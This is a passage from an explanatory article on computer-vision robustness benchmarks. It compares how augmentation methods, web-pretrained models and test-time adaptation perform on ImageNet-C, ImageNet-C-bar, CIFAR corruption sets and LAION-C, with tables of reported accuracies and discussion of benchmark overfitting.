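| Caustic refraction | Distortion like a view through rippling water | 42.8 | 39.8 |

The individual corruptions still vary in difficulty, even though their average difficulty was matched. The plain network misclassifies about a third of images under sparkles and 85% under concentric waves.

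The CIFAR-10 version shares five corruptions with the ImageNet version: blue noise sample, brown noise, checkerboard, sparkles and inverse sparkles. Its other five are circular motion blur, random lines, ripples, a "pinch and twirl" warp, and transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that shifts the colours of a picture relative to one another.

### Results for the augmentation methods

Mintun and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with seven versions trained using augmentation. The next table gives their average error on each set in percent, not divided by AlexNet's error. The gain is the reduction in error relative to the plain network, in percentage points, and the last column is the gain on the new set divided by the gain on the old one.

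| Training | ImageNet-C | Gain | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | – | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 3.1 | 55.7 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 5.7 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT, 3×3 version | 48.8 | 9.3 | 53.9 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 11.5 | 51.0 | 6.7 | 58% |
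| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 17.1 | 48.3 | 9.4 | 55% |

All seven methods have a higher error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, while the plain network's error is slightly lower. The ranking of the methods also changes. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on ImageNet-C-bar. ANT is slightly ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C but behind it on ImageNet-C-bar.

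Patch Gaussian loses the most, as expected from the distances in the previous section, because its training images resemble the noise corruptions and little else. Its remaining gain of 1.1 points is small but probably not due to chance, since scores on the new set varied by only about 0.2 to 0.4 points between training runs.

Mintun and colleagues trained the plain, AutoAugment, Stylized-ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and AugMix networks themselves, five times each. For ANT and the two DeepAugment versions, they used single networks released by the original researchers, who had trained with other settings, so part of the gain for those three may come from the settings.

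The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10, where the researchers trained every network themselves, ten times each:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |

Patch Gaussian's remaining gain on CIFAR-10-C-bar comes entirely from the blue noise sample corruption, where it cuts the error from 42.9% to 9.0%. Over the other nine corruptions, its average error is 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for the plain network. On chromatic aberration, a real lens fault, it raises the error from 42.9% to 59.5%.

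### Is the new set harder in general?

The higher errors could mean that ImageNet-C-bar is harder for any network that outperforms the plain one. To check, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. The models' errors, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on loosely labelled images | 38.1 | 39.2 |
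| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three of the five do better on the new set, one does about the same, and one does about a point worse. Unlike the augmentation methods, they show no consistent drop.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) also tested standard networks on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. A ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe classified 46.4% of images correctly on ImageNet-C and 47.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. A ResNet-101 got 55.4% on both. A DenseNet-121 scored 1.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and a large ResNeXt-101 scored 0.2 points higher. The two sets are therefore about equally hard for ordinary convolutional networks over a wide range of accuracy.

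Noisy Student training slightly complicates the first control. It lowers EfficientNet-B0's error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, keeping a third of its gain, about the same share as Stylized-ImageNet. Overlap between Noisy Student's augmentations and ImageNet-C may explain part of that loss too, although this comparison involves only one pair of networks.

A vision transformer scores 3.4 points better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Vaish and colleagues found a larger difference for a compact transformer with convolutional layers, which had 43.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 50.3% on ImageNet-C-bar with standard training. The two sets match in difficulty for the type of network that Mintun and colleagues used to match them. On other networks, a method's scores on the two sets are comparable only after subtracting the same network's scores with standard training.

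### Dependence on a few corruptions

ImageNet-C-bar has only ten corruptions, so one or two can have a large effect on the average. Mintun and colleagues noticed that every method improved on the blue noise sample corruption, and that AutoAugment did unusually well on checkerboard, perhaps because its rotations and shifts leave empty areas in the training images. When they left out these two corruptions, the average error was 57.4% for the plain network, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix.

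The next table extends the check to the other methods. It gives their gains over the plain network, in points, calculated from the published error for each corruption.

| Training | All ten corruptions | Without blue noise sample and checkerboard | Without blue noise sample only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ANT, 3×3 version | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
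| AugMix | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepAugment | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 9.4 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

ANT's gain almost disappears without the blue noise sample corruption. ANT cuts the error on that corruption from 68.6% to 35.8%, but it does worse than the plain network on six of the other nine corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues chose which two corruptions to remove after seeing the results, and a different choice can help a method instead. AutoAugment gains nothing on concentric sine waves or inverse sparkles. Without those two, it gains 2.7 points, close to its gain on ImageNet-C. AutoAugment's score therefore depends too much on which corruptions are included to support a firm conclusion either way. Patch Gaussian does poorly whichever two are removed.

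Even the best combination, DeepAugment with AugMix, improves unevenly across the corruptions. It lowers the error by 34 points on blue noise sample, 31 on single-frequency noise and 15 on concentric waves. These three corruptions provide about 85% of its total gain, and the error on each of the other seven changes by less than four points.

### How much of the progress is real?

ImageNet-C overstates the benefit of all seven methods. Patch Gaussian and AugMix score about the same on it, but on unfamiliar corruptions one of them does little better than no special training.

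The results are also evidence that progress on ImageNet-C is not all overfitting. AugMix, DeepAugment and the two combined keep 55 to 60% of their gains on corruptions chosen to be unlike the benchmark, or 34 to 39% if blue noise sample is excluded. All three change the training images in many different ways, while Patch Gaussian and ANT mainly add noise. This fits the earlier explanation that a broad scheme can help with an unfamiliar corruption by producing only occasional images close to it.

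Stylized-ImageNet doesn't fit this explanation well. Its painted textures are far from every corruption in ImageNet-C, so switching to dissimilar corruptions should not hurt it, yet it keeps only a third of its gain. This is likely in part because style transfer helps mostly against high-frequency corruptions, and Mintun and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C-bar has fewer of those. Apart from blue noise sample, Stylized-ImageNet gains most on single-frequency noise (79.0% to 69.2%) and concentric waves (84.7% to 79.6%). The two test sets therefore differ in their mix of frequencies as well as in their similarity to the training images, and the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

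### Objections to the new set

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are artificial, and few real photographs contain concentric rings or a checkerboard. A method's performance on plasma noise may not predict how well it works on a security camera or in the rain. The set tests transfer between synthetic corruptions, and Mintun and colleagues did not study real degradations. For those, they propose looking for synthetic corruptions as close as possible to real faults, whereas they chose the corruptions in this set to be dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C.

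The artificiality of the corruptions matters less for detecting overfitting, because a method that makes a network tolerant of image damage in general should improve its results on strange damage as well as familiar damage. Some of the strange corruptions have ordinary counterparts. Checkerboard hides part of the picture, as do the border and obstruction corruptions of Laugros and colleagues. Networks trained with Stylized-ImageNet or ANT have higher errors than the plain network on all three.

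Blue noise sample has much in common with impulse noise, although the distance measure places the two far apart. Any method that helps against impulse noise therefore also gains on the new set, so the shares in the main table are probably too high. This strengthens the finding that gains shrink there.

Because ImageNet-C-bar is public, researchers can design or tune methods for its ten corruptions, as happened with ImageNet-C, and it is then no longer a held-out test. Training can also overlap with the set unintentionally. For example, Vaish and colleagues train on images with added waves, and one of the set's corruptions, single-frequency noise, is itself a wave pattern with one spacing. They marked TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, as overlapping with ImageNet-C, but did not mark their own method as overlapping with ImageNet-C-bar.

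Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. Their procedure works on any pool of candidate corruptions, so researchers can use it to make a new test set when methods begin to overfit to the old one.

### Later methods on both ImageNet sets

Modas and colleagues tested PRIME on both sets. Vaish and colleagues tested their wave augmentation on both, alone and combined with PRIME. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy in percent.

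| Study | Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues | Plain | 39.2 | 40.0 | – |
| | AugMix | 48.3 | 46.5 | 71% |
| | DeepAugment | 52.6 | 48.3 | 62% |
| | PRIME | 55.0 | 49.6 | 61% |
| Vaish and colleagues | Plain | 39.2 | 39.9 | – |
| | PRIME | 49.2 | 46.4 | 65% |
| | Waves | 46.2 | 47.6 | 110% |
| | PRIME + waves | 53.9 | 54.2 | 97% |

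The first study largely reproduces Mintun and colleagues' result with a different plain network and different training settings. AugMix and DeepAugment again keep between half and three-quarters of their gains on the new corruptions. PRIME scores best on both sets but keeps about the same share of its gain as DeepAugment. Its improvement is spread more widely, and it beats the plain network on all ten new corruptions. On plasma noise, PRIME gains 12 points, while DeepAugment gains 2 and AugMix loses 1.

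The share of the accuracy gain that carries over to the new corruptions depends on the network and the images. With the smaller ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet categories, PRIME raised accuracy by 21.9 points on the old corruptions and 9.9 points on the new ones, a share of 45%. AugMix's share was 54% in the same setting.

In the second study, waves alone help slightly more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and adding them to PRIME nearly closes the gap between the two sets. This is probably due in part to overlap between the waves and single-frequency noise. Adding waves to PRIME raised accuracy by 7.8 points on ImageNet-C-bar, 4.7 on ImageNet-C and 3.0 on ImageNet-3DCC, a third set whose corruptions account for a scene's three-dimensional layout. Overlap would explain why the gain was largest on ImageNet-C-bar, which contains a wave pattern. But accuracy improved on all three sets, so the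 method is not merely an adaptation to one corruption. Excluding single-frequency noise and concentric waves from the ImageNet-C-bar average would show how much of the gain is independent of such patterns.

In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) mixed training pictures with 14,230 fractals and 4,700 images that strongly activate individual units of a neural network. This cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix cut it to 56.5%. They report ImageNet-C results only as mCE, which PixMix lowered from 78.2 to 65.8, so the absolute gains on the two sets are not comparable. In proportion, PixMix removed 27% of the plain network's error on ImageNet-C-bar and 16% of its mCE on ImageNet-C, while AugMix removed 7% and 9%.

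PixMix thus reverses the usual pattern, most likely because its training images resemble part of ImageNet-C-bar, just as Patch Gaussian's resemble part of ImageNet-C. It reduces error most on concentric waves (86% to 48%), single-frequency noise (80% to 47%) and plasma noise (77% to 48%), which together provide about 60% of its improvement. All three lay a pattern over the picture, as PixMix does when it mixes in a fractal. However, PixMix also gained 13 points on inverse sparkles, where no method that Mintun and colleagues tested had made much difference.

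The reversal does not appear on the CIFAR versions, where the researchers report both sets on the same scale. PixMix lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 50.0% to 30.5% with the old corruptions and from 52.0% to 36.7% with the new ones, so its gain on the new corruptions was 78% of its gain on the old ones. For AugMix, the figure was 74%. CIFAR-10-C-bar includes no plasma noise or wave patterns, which is consistent with the explanation that these corruptions caused the ImageNet result.

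### Stylised synthetic images

The most recent results on both sets come from a method that Siedel and colleagues published in December 2025. It trains on a mixture of real and generated images, restyles some of both to look like random paintings, and adds TrivialAugment. They tested it on three datasets of small images, including TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories at 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent on the fifteen old corruptions and the ten new ones. Random erasing, included for comparison, blanks out a random part of each training image.

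| Training | CIFAR-10: old | CIFAR-10: new | CIFAR-100: old | CIFAR-100: new | TinyImageNet: old | TinyImageNet: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.6 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Random erasing | 72.9 | 78.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| Stylised synthetic | 91.4 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

The new method is well ahead of AugMix on both the old and new corruptions for all three datasets, so the improvement is not specific to the old benchmark. But its gain on the new corruptions is only 79% of its gain on the old ones for CIFAR-10, 65% for CIFAR-100 and 56% for TinyImageNet. For AugMix, the figures are 80%, 78% and 26%. On CIFAR-100, the new method leads AugMix by 8 points on the old corruptions and by 3 on the new ones. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three training runs for each method, which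 may inflate the scores slightly but should affect the methods about equally.

Random erasing is another method whose benefit depends on the test set. It gains 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 7.9 on the new CIFAR-10 corruptions, which include a checkerboard and random lines that cover parts of the image. It would seem to do almost nothing for robustness if judged only by CIFAR-10-C.

With twice as much training, extra noise and random erasing, the method scored 93.5% on the old CIFAR-10 corruptions and 88.4% on the new ones. On CIFAR-100, the longer training raised both scores, to 74.9% and 64.3%, but left a gap of more than ten points between them.

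Siedel and colleagues also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on TinyImageNet. Compared with plain fine-tuning, their method raised its accuracy by 7.4 points on the old corruptions (here including the four validation ones) and by 3.4 points on the new ones. This newer architecture, with large-scale pretraining, therefore gained a little under half as much on the new corruptions as on the old ones, much like the ResNet-50 networks of 2021.

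## LAION-C and models trained on web images

Researchers who write an augmentation method know exactly which operations it contains, so they can check it for overlap with a test. They know much less about what a training set scraped from the web contains. LAION-400M, for example, is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images that software gathered without anyone checking them. A network trained on it may do well on ImageNet-C because its training images contained similar corruptions, even if its developers used no augmentation resembling them.

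The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a cat".

### Networks trained only on generated images

If exposure matters, a network should do worse on corruptions that its training images rarely contain. Image generators are useful for testing this because they mostly produce sharp, clean pictures. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam et al., 2024) compared networks trained only on Stable Diffusion images with networks trained on photographs. It tested them on five corruptions from ImageNet-C and five from ImageNet-3DCC. The last column of the table is accuracy on the corrupted images as a share of accuracy on clean ones.

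| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ten corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million photographs | 80.1 | 53.0 | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9 | 14.4 | 34% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 76.8 | 53.6 | 70% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0 | 25.4 | 50% |
| CLIP | 400 million web images | 68.3 | 45.6 | 67% |
| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1 | 23.5 | 43% |

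The networks trained on generated images are less accurate on clean images than those trained on web images, and they lose a much larger share of their accuracy under corruption. Under JPEG compression, CLIP's accuracy is 42% after training on web images and 16% after training on generated ones.

The number of images doesn't explain the gap. In a second experiment, which used only ImageNet-C corruptions, CLIP kept 44% of its clean accuracy after training on 64 million web images, but only 31% after training on 371 million generated ones. After training on a random mixture of 371 million real and generated images, it kept 52%, the same as for web images alone. This agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that a network needs only occasional examples of a corruption to tolerate it.

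Singh and colleagues conclude that collections of real images already contain common corruptions and that generated collections lack them. That is plausible, but generated pictures also differ from photographs in texture and variety. The prompts also mattered. A ViT-B trained on 16 million pictures generated from bare category names kept 42% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C corruptions. It kept 54% when the pictures were generated from the 80 phrases that CLIP's developers use for classification. Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of the pictures. However, the 80 phrases include requests for blurry, pixelated and JPEG-corrupted photos, so exposure to corruptions may account for some of it.

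### Removing similar pictures from the training set

A more direct test is to remove the suspect images from a web dataset and retrain. Two studies have done this for image styles such as sketches and paintings, but not for corruptions. Their results seem to conflict at first.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) combined about 200 million LAION images with the ImageNet training set. They used a CLIP network's features to measure how close each training image was to the images in a test set of sketches. About 3% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. The researchers then deleted the 8.3 million LAION images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, and trained a new CLIP network on the remaining images.

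CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%, so near-copies of the test images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

A year later, much the same group found that the deletion had left at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other artistic depictions in the training set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from artistic depictions, and kept 57 million images that it classified as photographs with high confidence. A CLIP network trained on these classified 17.8% of artistic test images correctly, while one trained on 57 million random LAION images classified 39.6% correctly. On photographs, the network trained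 only on photographs did slightly better (39.7% against 37.0%).

The two results are compatible. Deleting pictures that look like particular test images does little harm while many others in the same style remain, but deleting the whole style removes more than half of the accuracy. The equivalent of the second experiment for ImageNet-C would be to train on web images with no noise, blur or visible compression. No one appears to have done this, and it would be difficult, because most photographs on the web are JPEG files and blur has no clear threshold. The 57 million photographs wouldn't work, because they were sorted by style, which doesn't exclude blurred ones.

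### Exposure does not guarantee tolerance

Ordinary corruptions still affect models trained on web images. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They measured how much each edit changed the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image, and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits also lowered accuracy on tasks that used those numbers.

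Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested four families of models that answer questions about pictures. Mild glass blur cut accuracy on one question set by about 8 points on average, while enlarging a shrunken picture and elastic transformation caused drops of up to 34 points. The results for glass blur and elastic transformation fit the exposure argument, since both are rarer online than noise or compression, but the result for enlarged pictures does not, since enlarged low-resolution pictures are very common online.

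### The six distortions of LAION-C

*LAION-C* argues that any realistic corruption probably occurs somewhere in a web-scale collection, so a test of unfamiliar corruptions has to use artificial ones. It uses six distortions, each with five levels.

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
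| Glitched | Slides blocks of the picture sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 blocks | 20 blocks |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, slanted strokes | 224 columns of strokes | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on 16-pixel squares cut from other pictures | 100 squares | 1,200 squares |
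| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14×14 grid | Change of 50 out of 255 | Change of 150 to 255 |

Even at the mildest level, the shapes hide about 62% of the object and the stickers 66%. At the strongest level, both hide more than 90%.

LAION-C's pictures come from the ImageNet validation set. So that people could take the same test as models, the researchers grouped ImageNet's labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and removed pictures that fitted more than one. Each category has 273 pictures, enough for a three-point difference between two models to be statistically significant. With six distortions at five levels, that makes 131,040 images. The researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess, getting about 6% right.

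### Is LAION-C less familiar than ImageNet-C?

The paper gives three arguments that web-trained networks have met the ImageNet-C corruptions more often than the new ones.

The researchers searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures for noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The search does not show how common such pictures are in the collection. Some of LAION-C's new distortions also have counterparts online. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the Glitched program was inspired by a public tool for making glitch images.

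Web-trained networks do very well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. The researchers take this as a sign that LAION-C is less familiar to the networks, but a test can also be harder because it destroys more of the picture. They started with a larger pool of distortions, found that current models performed well on the simpler ones, and chose distortions hard enough to challenge those models, which partly explains the low scores. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of ImageNet-C-bar to that of ImageNet-C.

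Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It classified 49.8% of images correctly on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and 16.2% on LAION-C at the middle level. Because the network had no web-scale training, the drop can't come from losing the benefit of that training, so LAION-C is harder. A web-trained network's low score on LAION-C is therefore weak evidence that its ImageNet-C score came from exposure to similar corruptions in training.

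**Feature distance.** The researchers calculated the Fréchet Inception distance between sets of images, using features from a CLIP network. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is the best of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on classifier accuracy. But the researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty, so the larger distance may partly reflect more severe corruption. The CLIP network was also trained on web images. If it has learned to ignore blur, its features for blurred images will be close to those for ordinary ones.

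Together, the arguments make it likely that most LAION-C distortions are rarer online than noise or blur, but they don't show how much of any network's ImageNet-C score comes from exposure to similar corruptions during training.

### Scores of the networks

The researchers tested 58 vision models. On ImageNet-C, the models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even at high severity, which leaves less room to tell good models apart. On LAION-C, scores ranged from under 20% to 67.5%. Among 40 models that reached at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs ranked in the same order on both.

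The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. Clean accuracy is for the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the other two columns are for the 16 LAION-C categories. "Masked" means the network first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Model | Pretraining | Clean | LAION-C | Stickers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 30 million images, masked | 89.8 | 67.5 | 53.4 |
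| ViT-L, CLIP | 400 million web images | 88.3 | 57.8 | 22.4 |
| ViT-H, CLIP | 2 billion LAION images | 88.6 | 57.3 | 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 2 billion LAION images | 87.6 | 42.3 | 23.2 |
| BEiT-v2, large | ImageNet, masked | 87.4 | 47.7 | 43.8 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | Larger ImageNet collection | 85.5 | 47.1 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches, CLIP | 2 billion LAION images | 85.4 | 36.4 | 19.2 |
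| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2 | 19.9 | 7.0 |

Pretraining on web images gives no obvious advantage on LAION-C. BEiT-v2, which never trained on LAION, beats a LAION-trained ConvNeXt with almost the same clean accuracy. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet also beats one pretrained on LAION, although the ImageNet model's smaller patches probably helped. If the LAION models beat the same rivals on ImageNet-C, that would be good evidence that they benefited from seeing similar corruptions in pretraining, because comparing the same pairs on both benchmarks would control for LAION-C being harder.

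The scores on Stickers suggest that LAION-C has an overlap problem of its own. In the published results, the four networks pretrained by filling in hidden patches score between 34.6% and 53.4% on Stickers, while none of the other twelve scores above 24.6%. An image with hidden patches looks much like one with squares pasted over it, so masked pretraining may help on Stickers for the same reason that Patch Gaussian helps on the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C. The researchers also give masked pretraining as a possible reason for the good results on covered images, but they treat the effect as robustness rather than overlap.

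### Fine-tuning on the exact distortions

Low scores could mean the distortions leave nothing to recognise. To check, the researchers further trained the ViT-H network from the table on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with LAION-C distortions applied.

| Distortion | Before | After | After, strongest level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
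| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |

The distorted pictures therefore hold enough information for a network to classify most of them, except at the strongest level of Mosaic, where the fine-tuned network got 47.7% right, and the two strongest levels of Stickers, where it got 31.8% and 14.3%. The researchers acknowledge that the network may use cues that people would not. After fine-tuning, accuracy on clean pictures in the 16 categories fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

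The figures for Stickers and Geometric Shapes are less certain than the rest because they don't match the accuracies the paper lists for each level. For Stickers, the accuracies at each level average 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after, not 24.6% and 67.4%. For Geometric Shapes, they average 12% before fine-tuning, not 64.4%. Fine-tuning improves accuracy considerably in both sets of figures, but the discrepancy makes the comparison between masked and other networks on Stickers less certain.

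This experiment also shows how easy it is to overfit to LAION-C. A developer who applied the six distortion programs to the training images would get an excellent score, but it wouldn't measure how well the model handles other distortions. The researchers ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

### The comparison with people

Nineteen students took the same test in a darkened cabin. Each judged 600 pictures, half with one distortion and half with another, for a total of 11,400 trials and about six students per distortion. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students received a small bonus for high scores.

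| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

People and networks are close on the first three distortions, and the best networks are far ahead on the other three. The comparison slightly favours the networks, because it compares the best of dozens of models with the best of about six people. But the giant EVA model alone averages 67.5% over all six distortions, while the best human scores on each distortion average 55.2%. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people were far ahead on most distortions.

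This is good evidence that exposure to similar images in training does not explain all of the progress. Nobody trained these networks on the LAION-C distortions. Their training data probably included some images resembling Stickers, but it seems unlikely to have included many resembling the Luminance Checkerboard. *LAION-C* concludes that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input.

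However, the networks do not succeed in the same way as people. The error consistency between networks and people was at most about 0.4, where 0 means that two observers agree on which pictures they get right only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they get exactly the same pictures wrong. On heavily covered pictures, the networks probably use the background that is still visible. A network trained on ImageNet can learn that certain backgrounds go with certain objects, which helps on this test but would help much less where objects appear against different backgrounds.

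The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept text and images, on 48,000 of the images. The models scored 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average person. They were told to answer with one word from the list of 16 and to guess when unsure. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, reports that such details can strongly affect a model's score, for instance when testers discard answers outside the list. A difference of a few points between these two models and the other networks therefore means little.

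None of the six distortions closely imitates a camera fault, except perhaps Glitched, which looks something like a damaged video file. A high LAION-C score is evidence that a network tolerates strange images, but it is a poor predictor of performance on photos affected by motion blur or a dirty lens.

### Adaptation methods on both benchmarks

LAION-C can also serve as a held-out test for methods developed on ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues used it this way for test-time adaptation, which keeps adjusting a network after training. They tuned each method's settings only on the first dataset and corruption, then kept them fixed for the rest. The table gives the accuracy of the same vision transformer, in percent.

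| Method | ImageNet-C, severity 5 | LAION-C, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.8 | 16.2 |
| Tent | 58.1 | 0.8 |
| ViDA | 56.5 | 6.0 |
| EATA | 59.9 | 23.4 |
| DPCore | 61.7 | 24.5 |
| DOCO (Yang and colleagues' method) | 60.6 | 26.3 |

All five methods gain 7 to 12 points on ImageNet-C. On LAION-C, three of them keep most of that gain, but Tent and ViDA leave the network much worse than with no adaptation. Tent adjusts a network to make its answers more confident, which probably helps when about half of the answers are right and reinforces mistakes when five in six are wrong. The collapse may therefore be due more to LAION-C's difficulty than to its unfamiliarity. Testing a milder level of the same distortions would help to separate the two.

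## Choosing and reporting held-out corruptions in practice

The experiments described so far were designed to detect overfitting, but most published ImageNet-C scores come from researchers trying to show that a new method works. Their scores can reveal overfitting only if they also test on corruptions unlike those they used for training and tuning.

### Corruption robustness as a second learning task

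Mintun and colleagues treat augmentations as a training set and corruptions as a test set, which makes corruption robustness a second learning task on top of ordinary classification.

Researchers usually divide the data for a task into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final measurement. Mintun and colleagues point out that image researchers have sometimes neglected this split because modern photo collections are so large and varied. That reason does not apply to the second task, generalizing to new corruptions, because ImageNet-C has only fifteen corruptions to test on.

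ImageNet-C contains 50,000 photographs, each altered by 15 corruptions at 5 severities, for a total of 3.75 million images. That is enough to measure a network's accuracy on fog very precisely, but adding another million foggy images would provide almost no information about its accuracy on a sixteenth corruption.

Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and testing on a dissimilar one. A random split could put Gaussian noise in the validation set and shot noise in the test set, and these are so similar that tuning on the first would in effect be tuning on the second.

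The argument for holding out corruptions applies when nobody knows which corruptions the network will face. A company whose cameras overlook a foggy harbour should train and test on fog, and a good result there is not overfitting. The split between training and test corruptions matters when a researcher presents a score as evidence of performance on unknown corruptions, which is how most people interpret ImageNet-C scores.

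### The four extra corruptions

The four validation corruptions of ImageNet-C resemble its test corruptions to varying degrees, which limits their use as a held-out set. Two are very close to test corruptions. Speckle noise is pixel noise, like three of the test corruptions, and Gaussian blur, like defocus blur, averages each pixel with its neighbours. Saturate changes colour intensity across the whole picture, much as contrast and brightness change its tones. Spatter is the least similar because it covers parts of the picture with drops or mud, although snow and frost also partly cover the picture.

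This closeness makes the four useful for tuning but poor for detecting overfitting. A validation set that resembles the test set predicts the test score well, but it misses the same failures the test set misses.

In one experiment, the teacher-student study *BIRD* trained a teacher on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, then fine-tuned a student on clean CIFAR-100 pictures with a penalty that pushed it to arrange pictures internally as the teacher did. Averaged over three network designs, the student's accuracy on clean pictures and the four extra corruptions together rose from 52.6% to 57.1%, against 54.9% for the next best method.

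The student never trained on corrupted images, so the result is good evidence that robustness can transfer between networks and between sets of categories. It is weak evidence about robustness to new corruptions, because the four held-out corruptions are so similar to the other fifteen.

The researchers also chose which layer to match partly by how informative its features remained on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, the same task used to test the students in the experiment above. For methods with extra settings, they tried a range of values and reported the best performance. They found that matching a layer a few positions away made little difference, so the layer choice probably inflated the score only slightly. Testing the same students on the CIFAR-100 version of ImageNet-C-bar would answer the question about new corruptions without further training.

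### Ten papers from 2025 and 2026

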